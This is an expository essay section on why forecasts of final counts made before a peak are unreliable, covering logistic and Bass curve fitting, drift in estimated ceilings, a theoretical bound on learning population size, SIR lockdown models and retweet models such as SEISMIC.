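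Suppose researchers forecast the final counts of posts after one hour and again after three. In this invented example, the error falls from 45% to 30% for posts that peak between those times, and from 32% to 25% for posts that peaked in the first hour. The gap between the groups shrinks from 13 percentage points to 5. If the longer window would otherwise have helped both groups equally, passing the peak accounts for 8 points of the original gap and the kind of post for the other 5. To measure how much error comes from not knowing the peak's height and how much from not knowing its timing, researchers could rerun the one-hour forecasts with the true peak height, as suggested for the WeChat articles, and then add the true peak time.

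Some of the 8 points could still come from luck after the first hour, as in the WeChat comparison. Sorting the posts by whether their rate was still rising at the end of the first hour would avoid this, but the rising group would mix posts about to peak with posts that had hours of growth ahead.

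## What happens when a growth curve is fitted before the peak?

A growth curve describes the whole rise and fall of the rate, and its ceiling can lie anywhere above the current count, so a forecaster who fits one does not have to treat the highest rate so far as the peak. But the ceiling is hard to estimate from early data because it has very little effect on them.

The usual fitting method is least squares. For a logistic curve, a computer tries many combinations of the ceiling K, the growth constant r and the peak time τ. For each combination, it calculates the count on every day of the observation window, squares the daily differences between the calculated and actual counts, and adds them up. The combination with the smallest sum is the best fit, and its K is the forecast of the final count.

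Suppose an item has a cumulative count of 200 on day 0 and 2,000 on day 6. For any ceiling above 2,000, a logistic curve passes exactly through both counts.

| Ceiling | r | Day 3 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Day 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.46 | 714 | 1,479 | 2,000 | 3,636 |
| 10,000 | 0.42 | 667 | 1,414 | 2,000 | 4,667 |
| 20,000 | 0.40 | 648 | 1,387 | 2,000 | 5,386 |
| None (exponential growth) | 0.38 | 632 | 1,363 | 2,000 | 6,325 |

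The curves nearly coincide up to day 6 but are far apart by day 9. Suppose the true ceiling is 10,000 and the forecaster has only the counts for days 0, 3 and 6. If the day 3 count is 7% too high, the best fit has a ceiling of 5,000, and if it is 5% too low, the best fit has no ceiling. Statisticians call such a problem ill-conditioned, meaning that small changes in the data cause large changes in the answer.

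The table also shows that a higher ceiling goes with a lower r. In a logistic curve, the rate divided by the count is r(1 − C/K). Plotted against the count, this ratio is a straight line that starts at r and reaches zero at the ceiling. The early counts all lie near the left end of the line. A slightly flatter line through the same points starts a little lower and reaches zero much farther to the right.

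In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook (2025) fitted curves to 16 random points from a simulated logistic curve, after adding errors with a standard deviation of 5% of the ceiling. When all the points came from before the midpoint, the software failed to find a best fit. With points up to where the curve reaches 88% of its ceiling, the fitted ceilings ranged from 0.83 to 1.70 times the true one, and with points up to 95% they ranged from 0.90 to 1.18. The test is harsh because errors of that size are larger than the earliest counts, but more data from the same part of the curve would not have solved the problem. A reader of Cook's post fitted 10,000 points from the early part of the curve, which determined the growth constant to within about 10%. The ceiling stayed very uncertain because a later midpoint can offset a higher ceiling.

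Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, found the same order of events in simulated epidemics with a final size of 20,000. They used a logistic curve with an extra exponent that allows early growth to be slower than exponential, and repeated each experiment 500 times. Before the peak, they could estimate r and the exponent closely, with the upper end of the 95% interval less than 1.26 times the lower end. For the final size, the upper end typically fell below ten times the lower end only near the peak or after it. When they fitted the same curve to daily influenza cases in San Francisco in 1918, they restricted the final size to between 28,310 and 30,000. They took this range from the completed epidemic, so a forecaster could not have used it during the epidemic.

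### A ceiling that rises with the data

Marketing researchers met this problem with the Bass curve, in which sales in each period form a parabola when plotted against the number of people who have already bought. Bass estimated the parabola by ordinary regression. The curve's ceiling, the final number of buyers, is the point where the parabola comes back down to zero. Before the peak, the forecaster has data only from the parabola's rising left side.

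Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, noticed three patterns in published estimates. The estimated ceiling was often close to the number of buyers in the last period of the data. This is suspicious because studies stop at different stages of a product's life, and it is unlikely that so many markets were nearly full just when the data ended. The coefficient of imitation, q, tended to fall as researchers added later observations. It also tended to fall as the estimated ceiling rose, the same trade-off as in the table above.

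They then took 12 innovations and refitted the Bass curve as the data grew longer. On average, each 10% rise in the observed number of buyers went with these changes in the estimates:

- market size: about 5% higher
- coefficient of imitation, q: about 10% lower
- coefficient of innovation, p: about 15% higher

Suppose a manufacturer has 500,000 customers and a fitted market size of 1 million. When the number of customers reaches 550,000, the fitted market size grows to about 1.05 million. If the pattern continued, doubling the number of customers would raise the fitted market size by about 43%.

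Estimates can drift like this even when the Bass curve is the right model. Van den Bulte and Lilien simulated data from a Bass curve, added random noise, and fitted the same kind of curve to the result. The estimates drifted by about the same amounts as they had for the real products. They were also biased, and the bias was larger when the data were noisier, when there were fewer data points, and when the last count was further below the true ceiling. Under conditions typical of marketing, the fitted market size could be 20% too low, p 20% too low and q 30% too high.

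In the simulations, fitting alone produced the drift, but other causes may add to it in real markets. A growing population raises the true ceiling over time. Ignoring changes in prices and advertising, or differences between buyers, would also tend to raise the estimated market size as data arrive. When Van den Bulte and Lilien added parameters for such influences to the curves for six innovations, the drift became larger, because the same few data points then had to determine more unknowns. They concluded that the errors were large enough to make long-term forecasts from such curves problematic.

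### When the ceiling falls instead

According to Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, the drift can go either way, depending on the shape of the true curve. They used a more flexible formula, which allows people to differ in how inclined they are to buy:

share of eventual buyers who have bought by time t = (1 − e^(−bt)) / (1 + β e^(−bt))^α.

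If α is 1, this is the Bass curve, with b = p + q and β = q/p. Other values of α make the rise and fall more lopsided. Bemmaor and Lee simulated data from this formula and fitted the ordinary Bass curve to them. When the data had more "left skew" than a Bass curve, the estimated ceiling and p rose as data were added, while q fell. With more "right skew", the ceiling and p fell and q rose.

Statisticians usually call a curve right-skewed if it has a long tail on the right, but the results are easier to understand if the term means that the peak is on the right. In this sense, an item that rises slowly and falls quickly is right-skewed. A roughly symmetric curve fitted around the peak predicts a decline as slow as the rise, so the predicted final count starts too high and falls as later data are added. If the decline is slower than the rise, the predicted count starts too low and increases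 with later data.

Their 12 real products and practices include hybrid corn, colour television and compulsory schooling. The figures in Bemmaor and Lee's appendix show that, between the shortest and the longest set of data, the estimated ceiling rose for seven and fell for five. The coefficient of imitation moved in the opposite direction to the ceiling in all 12. Two medical technologies show how far the estimates can move:

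| Innovation | Observations | Estimated ceiling, as a share of potential adopters | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT scanners | 11 | 29.5% | 0.622 |
| CT scanners | 18 | 40.9% | 0.367 |
| Ultrasound | 11 | 100% | 0.504 |
| Ultrasound | 14 | 80.1% | 0.621 |

All of these fits included the peak, but the estimated ceiling can keep drifting after it. CT scanner adoption peaked in the ninth half-year, so the forecaster with 11 observations had already seen the rate begin to fall, and its estimated ceiling still rose by 39% afterwards. The appendix does not show how much worse the estimates would have been before the peak, because even the shortest data set for each innovation extends beyond it.

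Bemmaor and Lee found the same pattern as Van den Bulte and Lilien when they fitted the formula that had generated the data. The estimated ceiling rose and q fell as they added observations, although p showed no clear trend for the Bass curve. Fitting by itself thus seems to make the estimated ceiling drift upward, and a wrongly shaped curve can strengthen or reverse that drift.

Greater flexibility again had a drawback. On the real data, the flexible formula fitted past observations better than the Bass curve (average squared error 28.5 against 48.8), and its forecasts were slightly better one period ahead (average miss 4.65 against 5.05) but worse three periods ahead (7.51 against 6.43). CT scanners had by far the largest misses and dominate these averages. A forecast of the final count usually has to reach much further ahead than three periods.

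### Why the stated uncertainty is too small

Fitting software usually reports a standard error for each parameter, which forecasters use to calculate a range of plausible ceilings. Boswijk and Franses (2005), in *On the Econometrics of the Bass Diffusion Model*, found these ranges misleading for the Bass curve. In their simulations, the two most common fitting methods seriously overstated the precision of the estimates, and some estimates were also substantially biased.

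The problem comes from the methods' assumptions about random deviations. Actual sales can stay above or below the curve for some time before returning to it, so several high figures in a row may be little more evidence than one. The size of the deviations also changes. In an earlier version of the paper (2002), Boswijk and Franses argued that the count should be least uncertain near the start, when hardly anyone has bought, and near the ceiling, when nearly everyone who will buy has done so. They built both features into their own version of the model. They also proved that an estimate divided by its standard error does not follow the distribution normally used to calculate 95% ranges, so even a correct standard error would not give a correct range in the usual way. On 12 data series on the spread of compact discs, their version gave more accurate forecasts, and the older methods showed the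 same kind of bias as in the simulations.

Forecasting several periods ahead adds another error. In *On the Bass diffusion theory, empirical models and out-of-sample forecasting*, Franses (2003) showed that some regression versions of the Bass curve give biased forecasts when forecasters use each predicted count to predict the next. He recommended simulating many possible futures instead.

Methods that avoid textbook standard errors can also give ranges that are too narrow. Karami and colleagues calculated their ranges by simulating new data from each fitted curve and refitting the model, repeating both steps 300 times. At the longest observation windows, 104 of 135 sets of estimates across all their models had narrow ranges. In 27 of those 104 sets, the 95% ranges contained the true value less than 90% of the time, even though the fitted model was the one that had produced the data.

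### How much of the curve is enough?

Debecker and Modis (1994) made the most extensive attempt to measure the error in a logistic ceiling, in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*. They simulated data from logistic curves, varied the noise and the share of the curve that the data covered, and made about 35,000 fits. They compiled the results into tables where a forecaster can look up the likely error. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the ceiling will be off by less than 20%, with 90% confidence.

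In *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, Modis (2024) applied the tables to energy data ending in 2017 or early 2018. The rule of thumb is included here for comparison.

| Share of the curve covered | Data | Error in the ceiling | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | U.S. oil from fracking | ±30% | 95% |
| 50% | Simulations, points accurate to within 10% | less than 20% | 90% |
| 70% | World energy consumption | ±14% | 90% |
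| 85% | U.S. oil from standard wells | ±2.8% | 95% |

The error shrinks as the data cover more of the curve, but the rows also differ in noise and confidence level. If the errors followed a bell curve, an error of 20% at 90% confidence would be about 24% at 95%. However, *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) gives the rule for half the curve as ±20% with 95% confidence.

Using the tables before the peak is circular. To look up the error, the forecaster needs to know what share of the curve the data cover, which depends on the ceiling being estimated. Suppose an item has reached 3,000 and will end at 10,000, but the fitted ceiling is 6,000. The forecaster will believe the data cover half the curve, when they cover only 30%, and will look up an error that is too small.

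Such mistakes are likely because fitted ceilings tend to be too low. Modis writes that all fitting programs have this bias and that noisy data make it worse. He estimates that he has made between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic fits outside the simulations. To compensate for the bias, he fits the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keeps the highest reasonable ceiling. This usually means giving recent points more weight. The method relies on the forecaster's judgement, and it isn't clear how much of the bias it removes.

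This is compatible with Cook's simulations, where the most extreme ceilings were too high, because estimates can be too low in most cases and far too high in a few. Forecasters may also remove the highest estimates by discarding fits that produce no ceiling or by setting an upper limit. Several of the ceilings in Bemmaor and Lee's appendix are exactly 100%, which suggests such a limit.

### Can a ceiling estimated before the midpoint be trusted?

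Modis believes that a growth curve fitted before the peak can forecast the final count, if the forecaster states the error. He regards logistic growth as a natural law for anything that multiplies and competes for a limited resource. On this view, the curve already reflects events in the observation window, such as new competitors and policy changes, and only something unprecedented should make the item depart from it.

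Modis's forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates proved 18% too low ten years later, even though he had corrected for the tendency of such forecasts to come out low. Golden and Zantek published the failure. Modis replied that he had been unlucky and that 18% was within the expected error for data with 10% noise. He is right that a single miss of this size doesn't refute the error tables. But the miss was in the direction of the bias, and if an estimate tends to be low, the true count will too often be above a symmetric range around it.

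His fracking forecast is a clearer test, because the data covered only 30% of the fitted curve. He estimated that production would peak in February 2021, give or take a year and a half, and fall from 2,980 million barrels in 2020 to 2,037 million in 2025 and 651 million in 2030. The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) tracks a nearly identical category, oil from shale and similar rock. The EIA's *How much shale (tight) oil is produced in the United States?* puts production at about 3,040 million barrels in 2023. In 2024 it averaged 8.90 million barrels a day, according to the EIA's *Crude Oil and Natural Gas Production from Shale and Tight Formations*, or about 3,260 million over the year. By December 2025, the Permian Basin in Texas and New Mexico alone was producing 6.0 million barrels a day (EIA, 2026). At that rate it would produce 2,190 million a year, more than Modis had forecast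 for the whole country in 2025.

Nobody can check the predicted ceiling until production has nearly stopped. But output was rising in 2024, when the fitted curve had it well into its decline, even though the first part of the curve had fit the data well. Modis calls that early fit excellent.

The disagreement is over whether the forecaster knows the shape of the curve. Debecker and Modis fitted logistic curves to data generated from logistic curves, so their error ranges cover only random noise. If an item follows a Gompertz curve, a logistic forecast made at the peak is 26% too low even with perfect data, as in the earlier comparison of growth curves. This error is larger than the 20% that their rule allows for noise. Cook is sceptical that real items follow any simple formula, and his fits failed before the midpoint even though he had assumed one. Better software cannot fully solve the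 problem, because the error of any estimate from early data has a proven lower bound.

Even a curve that is mostly complete can mislead if the item changes. Total U.S. oil production followed a logistic curve closely until about 2008, when it had reached roughly 80% of the fitted ceiling. Then fracking grew rapidly, and production rose far above the curve. Modis treats fracking as a new "species" with its own curve, and the older kind of production still fits well when counted separately. But a forecaster who used the original curve in 2008 to predict the country's total production would still have been badly wrong.

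Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, takes a position between the two. His simulations confirm that standard methods tend to underestimate the ceiling, and that this can persist when the data cover 30% of the curve. But the estimates of growth and noise were roughly unbiased, so he used them to simulate data and measure how far the fitted ceiling falls short. The forecaster can then raise the real estimate accordingly. This corrects the average error, but individual estimates still vary widely.

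Wagenvoort combined recent data on solar power with the growth patterns of 120 past technologies. His median forecast for solar power in 2050 is about 80 petawatt-hours a year, roughly as much as all the useful energy the world consumes today, with a 90% prediction interval from 13 to 470. The top of the interval is 36 times the bottom, compared with less than twice for a range of ±30%.

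## How early can the final count be learned at all?

Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020) proved in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* that even a perfect fitting method would only partly solve the problem of ceilings that drift or explode. They assumed a forecaster who knows that the data come from a Bass curve or from the SIR model of epidemics, knows the growth parameters, and sees the exact time of every event, but doesn't know the population size, N. In the Bass model, N is the ceiling, called K above. In the SIR model, the final count is a share of N that depends on the basic reproduction number, about 80% if that number is 2.

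The theorem is about unbiased estimates, which are right on average. After m events, the expected squared error of such an estimate, divided by N², is at least of the order of

N²/m³.

"Of the order of" means up to a constant factor. The result holds while m is small compared with N. The error can be small only if m is well above N^(2/3), which is 10,000 events for a population of 1 million. In the SIR version, recoveries also count as events.

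### Where the bound comes from

If purchases followed a perfectly smooth Bass curve, exact data from any stretch of it, however short, would reveal the ceiling. Real purchases happen at random moments, so Baek and colleagues used a version of the model in which they arrive one at a time. Once i people have bought, the average rate is

λ = (q i + a)(1 − i/N),

where q is the coefficient of imitation and a is the rate of purchases by innovators at launch. The wait for the next purchase is random and follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation is as large as its mean.

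N appears only in the last factor. After 10,000 purchases, this factor is 0.990 if N is 1 million and 0.995 if N is 2 million. Doubling the market therefore changes the average wait by half a percent, while individual waits typically vary by 100%.

The proof measures what the waits reveal about N by their Fisher information. This is the expected square of the proportional change in the probability of the data when N changes by one. According to the Cramér–Rao inequality, a standard result in statistics, the variance of an unbiased estimate is at least one divided by the information. For the Bass model, the calculation has three steps:

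1. When N grows by one, λ changes by a proportion i/(N(N − i)), or about i/N² early on. The information in one exponential wait is the square of this, i²/N⁴.
2. The waits are independent, so their information adds up. The sum of i² from 1 to m is about m³/3, which gives a total of m³/(3N⁴).
3. The variance is therefore at least 3N⁴/m³. Dividing by N² gives a squared relative error of at least 3N²/m³.

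Because the information grows as the cube of the number of purchases, the second half of the purchases in an early window holds seven-eighths of it. The SIR proof is harder because the number of recoveries is random and the outbreak may die out, but the information is again of the order of m³/N⁴. A separate theoretical paper, *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models* (Melikechi, Young and colleagues, 2021), also concluded that noisy data from well before the peak are a poor basis for estimating the model's parameters.

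Most practical methods are biased, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, but they are limited by the same lack of information. Suppose a forecaster has seen 10,000 purchases and must decide whether the final count will be 1 million or 2 million, which were equally likely beforehand. The same formula for the waits implies that even the best possible rule would be right only about 56% of the time. To do much better, the forecaster needs information from outside the data.

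### Two-thirds of the way to the peak

For an item that will reach 1 million events, the first 10,000 are only 1% of the total, but they take a long time to arrive. When growth is nearly exponential, going from 1 event to 10 takes as long as going from 1,000 to 10,000. If buyers only imitate one another, starting from a single buyer, the item reaches 10,000 after about ln(10⁴)/q and peaks after about ln(10⁶)/q, so the 10,000th event comes about two-thirds of the way to the peak.

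The same holds for any N, because ln(N^(2/3)) is always two-thirds of ln(N). By then, an item that ends at 1,000 has reached 10% of its final count, and one that ends at 1 billion has reached 0.1%. Large SIR epidemics that start from a few cases also reach N^(2/3) infections no earlier than about two-thirds of the way to the peak, whatever the transmission and recovery rates.

This fraction depends on when counting starts. If a health agency starts counting when 1,000 people are already infected, an epidemic that will eventually infect 1 million people passes 10,000 only about a third of the way through the time between the first count and the peak.

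Products with many innovators are an exception, because advertising or the product's own appeal can bring in the first 10,000 customers before imitation matters much. Baek and colleagues calculated how the fraction changes with p/q, the ratio of the coefficients of innovation and imitation, as N becomes large. For a market of 1 million, their formula gives two-thirds if p/q is one in a million, one-third if it is one in a thousand, and zero if it is one in a hundred. The zero is a limit for very large markets. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.40, as in an earlier example, a market of 1 million reaches 10,000 purchases after 9% of the time to the peak.

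The table shows the smallest standard error the Bass formula allows for a final count of 1 million, and when each number of purchases is reached.

| Purchases so far | Smallest possible standard error, as a share of the final count | Time elapsed, as a share of the time to the peak (imitation only) | The same, for p = 0.01 and q = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,500% | 50% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 170% | 67% | 9% |
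| 20,000 | 60% | 72% | 16% |
| 50,000 | 15% | 79% | 31% |
| 100,000 | 5% | 84% | 46% |

At the two-thirds point, the best unbiased estimate is still typically off by more than the final count itself. Forecasters can begin to learn the final count around then, but they can't make a useful forecast until later, even under these ideal conditions. With real data they may have to wait much longer. In the Brazilian Zika outbreaks of 2015 and 2016, estimates of the final size converged only when the data extended slightly past the turning point, according to *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*.

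Marketing researchers had blamed their fitting methods for unstable estimates of the market size. Baek and colleagues reply that the instability is fundamental, which is true for products that spread almost entirely by imitation, but the last column casts doubt on this conclusion for other products. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.40, the smallest possible error has already fallen to 5% before the product is halfway to its peak, so the randomness of individual purchases cannot explain why estimates still drift around the peak. The other causes described earlier, such as a wrongly shaped curve, must matter more for such products.

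### What early data do reveal

The growth parameters are much easier to learn than N. In the SIR model, the number of events needed to estimate the transmission and recovery rates to a given accuracy does not depend on N, so 1,000 events are about as informative in a large country as in a small one. The squared error for these rates falls roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of events observed, compared with N²/m³ for N. Baek and colleagues proved that the coefficient of imitation in the Bass model is also always easier to learn than the ceiling.

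Their forecaster can separate transmission from recovery because the data record every recovery. Someone who sees only cases can learn only the difference between the two rates, which sets the speed of early growth. *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* shows that reported cases grow at this speed whether the health system finds half of all infections or one in twenty. That share has a visible effect only after the number of susceptible people has fallen noticeably.

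N can be unknown even when the population is known, because it depends on the share of infections that are reported. Baek and colleagues show that if this share is constant, the reported cases follow their own SIR model, with the same transmission and recovery rates but a smaller N. In a city of 1 million, N is 200,000 if the health system finds one infection in five and 100,000 if it finds one in ten. The final count of reported cases is half as large in the second case, but the early growth rate is the same.

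Two studies of epidemics indicate that the early growth rate is easier to estimate than the final size. *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1*, a study of the wave in England, notes that the early growth rate is easy to estimate, but many of the quantities that determine the size of a wave are difficult or impossible to infer from early data. In *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023) measured how much a forecaster can expect to learn about eight summary figures of an SIR outbreak from data on how many people are infected. The data often determined the final size and the basic reproduction number poorly, but determined the initial growth rate and the peak's timing and height better. The result for the height seems to conflict with the theorem, since the height is proportional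 to N. This is probably because Case and colleagues also considered later stages of an outbreak, and data that include the peak show its height directly.

### Tests on Amazon reviews and influenza

Baek and colleagues compared the theorem with two sets of real data. The first was weekly reviews of 100 randomly chosen electronics products on Amazon, each with more than four years of reviews and more than 100 reviews by the fourth year. They used the reviews as a stand-in for sales and fitted the Bass model. The second was US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention data on weekly visits to doctors for flu-like illness. They fitted the SIR model to 100 epidemics from this data, covering ten regions over the seasons from 2010 to 2019.

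In both cases they refitted the model as they added more of the data, choosing the parameters that made the observed counts most probable. Nobody knows the true N of an Amazon product or a flu season, so they treated the estimate from the full series as the truth. The average squared error stayed above the theoretical bound, and once errors were fairly small, it fell about as fast as the N²/m³ formula predicts. That the error stayed above the bound is weak evidence, because they set the bound's constant low enough for it to serve as a lower limit. The rate of decline is better evidence, because it roughly matched the formula even though the data were weekly totals and the models could not have been exactly right.

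A second test used the flu data to forecast the largest number of people infected at one time. This peak differs from the peak in new cases, but both occur after a substantial share of N has been infected. The table shows how often the forecast missed by more than 50%.

| Time of the forecast | N estimated from the data so far | N taken from the full season |
|---|---|---|
| 66% of the time to the peak | about 50% of epidemics | just over 10% |
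| At the peak | about 40% | – |

The median epidemic peaked in week 20, so the first row corresponds to about week 13. When N was estimated, large misses remained common until the peak and quickly became rarer after it.

The gap between the columns at 66% suggests that N causes most of the difficulty, as the theorem predicts. The gap probably overstates N's effect, because the full-season N came from data that included the peak and so already contained information about the height to be forecast. The flu data also don't record recoveries, so the researchers had to simulate the number of people infected from the weekly visits and an assumed recovery rate.

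The errors at the peak are far larger than the theorem's lower bound. For a Bass curve with a final count of 10,000, that bound is a standard error of only about 3%. Reporting errors and seasons that do not follow an SIR model probably account for most of the rest of the error.

### A 26% chance of a peak

A standard SIR epidemic that grows always peaks eventually, because it runs out of susceptible people. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, examined an epidemic that a lockdown might reverse much sooner, or might fail to reverse. They added a group of confined people to the SIR model, with a share of the susceptible entering confinement each day and a share of the confined leaving it. They assumed that only a small part of the population had been infected, so the supply of susceptible people hardly mattered.

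In the long run, the effective reproduction number under a lockdown is the basic one multiplied by the share of uninfected people who are not confined. If the result is below one, active cases peak and decline. If it is above one, growth slows after the lockdown begins, then continues exponentially at a lower rate until too few people are left to infect. Growth slows in both cases, so a slowdown does not show that a peak is coming.

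A small change in behaviour can decide whether active cases peak. With the middle values of the parameters that Castro and colleagues estimated for Spain's first COVID-19 wave, active cases double every 1.7 days before the lockdown and eventually every 31 days during it, without peaking. In that scenario, about 0.7% of confined people leave confinement each day. If 0.3% left, the researchers' formula would give a peak 87 days after the start of the lockdown, and if 0.2% left, after 62 days.

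Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, 18 days after schools and universities closed. They used a Bayesian method, which gives each combination of parameters a probability instead of picking a single best one. Combinations that led to a peak had a total probability of 26%, and in the other 74% the lockdown only slowed the epidemic. The model fitted the past well, but its 95% range for the future included both a levelling-off and continued exponential growth.

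Active cases in Spain peaked around 18 April. New daily cases must have peaked earlier, because active cases keep rising as long as new cases outnumber recoveries and deaths. The forecast was not necessarily wrong, since events with a 26% probability often happen. Spain also closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended, and Castro and colleagues think this may have helped cause the peak. Their 26% applied to the earlier, weaker lockdown, and nobody can know what would have happened if Spain had kept it.

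Forecasts made at the peak and three weeks after it had narrower ranges but were still uncertain. The actual counts moved away from the most likely path after about two weeks. With data up to 9 May, the date when active cases would fall below 1,000 was uncertain by about three months.

To test whether poor data caused the uncertainty, Castro and colleagues generated data from their own equations, with no noise or missing values. They chose parameters for which the lockdown does not produce a peak. A fit to the growth phase still allowed a wide range of future paths, and a longer series did not always narrow it.

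This experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's claim that such forecasts are impossible. The fit put the probability of a peak at only 3%, so it almost settled, correctly, a question that the Spanish data had left open. A forecaster who knew that the data were exact and the equations correct could also calculate the parameters from a few weeks of counts, just as exact data are enough to calculate the ceiling of a smooth Bass curve. The uncertainty remained because the fitting method allowed for random deviations of unknown size, which is reasonable because real counts always have some. The experiment therefore shows how sensitive forecasts are to slight uncertainty about the parameters, not that perfect data would be useless.

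### Random noise and changing conditions

Baek and colleagues cite Castro and colleagues among several studies that found SIR-type forecasts unreliable. They point out that earlier explanations, such as changes in behaviour, depend on the model's assumptions failing, while their own limit applies even when every assumption holds. The two arguments also differ on which quantity is hard to learn. In Baek and colleagues' theorem, N is hard to learn and the growth parameters are easy. Castro and colleagues' formula for active cases does not include N. The growth parameters are hard to learn in their case because people's behaviour changes them during the epidemic, and the data have only just begun to show the change.

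To get around the theorem, a forecaster can look for other evidence about N. One source is a survey of blood tests, which shows what share of the population has already been infected. If 1,000 of an eventual 1 million have been infected, a survey of 1,000 people would find one of them on average, too few to be useful. A survey of 100,000 would find about 100 and determine the share to within about 10%. Baek and colleagues prove that the survey has to be large compared with N/m, so a later survey can be smaller. Their two-stage method for forecasting COVID-19 in American counties used another source, data from places that had already passed their peak.

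A forecaster also needs evidence about behaviour, because such a survey would not show whether a lockdown will hold. Castro and colleagues suggest that location data from mobile phones could show how closely people follow the rules. They accept forecasts for the near future and probabilities for the longer term, provided measures and habits stay the same. They also warn against forecasting with the logistic and Gompertz curves. Both curves always flatten, so fitting either one rules out in advance the outcome that had a 74% probability in Spain.

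A decision may also need less precision than a forecast. In the appendix to the published version of their paper, Baek and colleagues consider a government that can pay a fixed cost to stop all further infections. They prove that any rule based only on observed infections and recoveries will, in some cases, cost at least on the order of N^(2/3) more than the best decision. For an epidemic of 1 million, that is roughly 1% of the total cost. This is a minimum, so actual losses could be larger, but the proof does not imply that a government must wait for a good forecast before acting.

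Even a forecaster who knew all the parameters exactly could not always predict the final count, because future events are random. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* examines outbreaks whose reproduction number, the average number of new cases each case causes, is below one, and which therefore die out. If such an outbreak begins with one case and its reproduction number is above about 0.41, the standard deviation of the final size is larger than its average. Randomness matters most when there are few cases, because chance differences between cases average out as their number grows.

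## What do models of sharing and citation predict while growth is still speeding up?

Self-exciting models assume that each share of a post temporarily raises the chance of further shares, because it shows the post to new people. Alan Hawkes described such processes in 1971, and seismologists use them to model earthquakes and their aftershocks. As in an epidemic, the outcome depends on the reproduction number, which here is the average number of further shares that each share directly causes. While that number is above one, the models give no finite forecast of the final count.

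### The final count as a sum

In the simplest version, the sharing rate at time t is the sum of n φ(t − tᵢ) over all earlier shares, where n is the reproduction number and tᵢ is the time of share i. The function φ (phi) describes how a share's effect fades with time, and the total area under it is one.

When the observation window closes, part of this effect is still to come. Suppose the shares so far will directly cause A more, the pending shares. These will cause nA others, which will cause n²A, and so on. Each pending share therefore leads to

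S = 1 + n + n² + n³ + …

shares in all, counting itself. Multiplying S by n removes the first term, so nS = S − 1 and S = 1/(1 − n). This gives the formula that Mishra, Rizoiu and Xie (2016), in *Feature Driven and Point Process Approaches for Popularity Prediction*, use for retweets:

forecast = count so far + A/(1 − n).

The table applies it to an invented post with 1,000 shares so far and 100 pending.

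| n | Shares from each pending share | Forecast final count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 1,500 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2,000 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 3,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 11,000 |
| 1 or more | infinite | none |

Raising n from 0.9 to 0.95, a change of less than 6%, doubles the number of shares still to come, so the forecaster has to know n more precisely the closer it is to one.

An infinite expected total is an average over all possible futures, some of which never end because the model has no limit on the number of people. It therefore doesn't mean that the post will spread forever. Real posts run out of people or interest, but the formula can't predict when.

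### SEISMIC

The best-known forecasting method of this kind is SEISMIC, which Zhao, Erdogdu and colleagues (2015), in *SEISMIC*, built for Twitter. It needs only the time of each retweet and the number of followers of each person who retweeted. From these it estimates the post's infectiousness, p, the probability that a follower who sees the post will retweet it:

p = R/E.

R is the number of retweets so far. E is the number of followers who have effectively had time to react. For each person who has posted or retweeted the item, the method multiplies their follower count by the share of reactions that normally arrive in the time since they shared it, then adds the results to get E. Zhao and colleagues estimated these reaction times from 15 posts by people with huge followings, because nearly all retweets of such posts should come directly from followers. The rate of reactions was steady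 for about five minutes and then declined as a power law.

If N is the total number of followers reached, including those who have yet to react, and f is the average number of followers per user, then

forecast = R + p(N − E)/(1 − p f).

This is the same sum as before, with p(N − E) pending retweets and a reproduction number of p f.

In an invented example, a post has 200 retweets and has reached 100,000 followers, of whom 60,000 have effectively had time to react. The average user has 240 followers. Then p is 1/300, the reproduction number is 0.8, and the forecast is 867 retweets. If 225 people had retweeted the post after the same exposure, the reproduction number would be 0.9 and the forecast would be 1,725. A count of 200 can easily vary by 25 through chance, which is enough to roughly double the forecast.

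Infectiousness can change as a post ages, so SEISMIC estimates it from only the second half of the post's life so far and gives the latest retweets the most weight. Including the initial burst would make the estimate too high.

A post's spread can also speed up without a reproduction number above one. When someone with a million followers retweets it, N jumps and the rate rises, but p may stay low. SEISMIC can then forecast the extra retweets before they arrive, which a method based on the running maximum cannot do. In the same tests, another method that treated the running maximum as the start of a power-law decline performed poorly throughout.

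### Posts in the explosive state

If p f is one or more, SEISMIC labels the post supercritical, or explosive, and gives no forecast. Among posts that eventually got at least 50 retweets, this happened to 1.80% after 15 minutes, 1.29% after an hour and 0.67% after six hours. One such post, about the death of the Libyan dictator Muammar Gaddafi, became the fifth most retweeted in the test. SEISMIC put it on a list of likely hits after 30 minutes, but the post stayed explosive for its first 70 minutes.

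The percentages probably understate how many posts were still accelerating. Because the audiences of different users overlap, Zhao and colleagues reduced f in the denominator, setting the reduced value to 20. With this value, a post counts as explosive only if at least 5% of the followers who see it retweet it. In the example above, each pending retweet would then lead to 1.07 retweets instead of 5. They report that this setting had little effect on accuracy, so SEISMIC's success is weak evidence about whether the geometric series works near its limit.

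They also multiplied the predicted remainder by a factor that depends on the post's age: 0.80 after ten minutes, 0.56 after an hour and 0.33 after six hours. They chose these factors to minimise the median percentage error. Before the corrections, forecasts made after an hour were about right on average, so lowering them must have made them too low on average.

Zhao and colleagues tested SEISMIC on Twitter data from October and November 2011, taking the number of retweets after 14 days as the final count. Mishra and colleagues later retested it on a sample of 30,463 posts from the same data.

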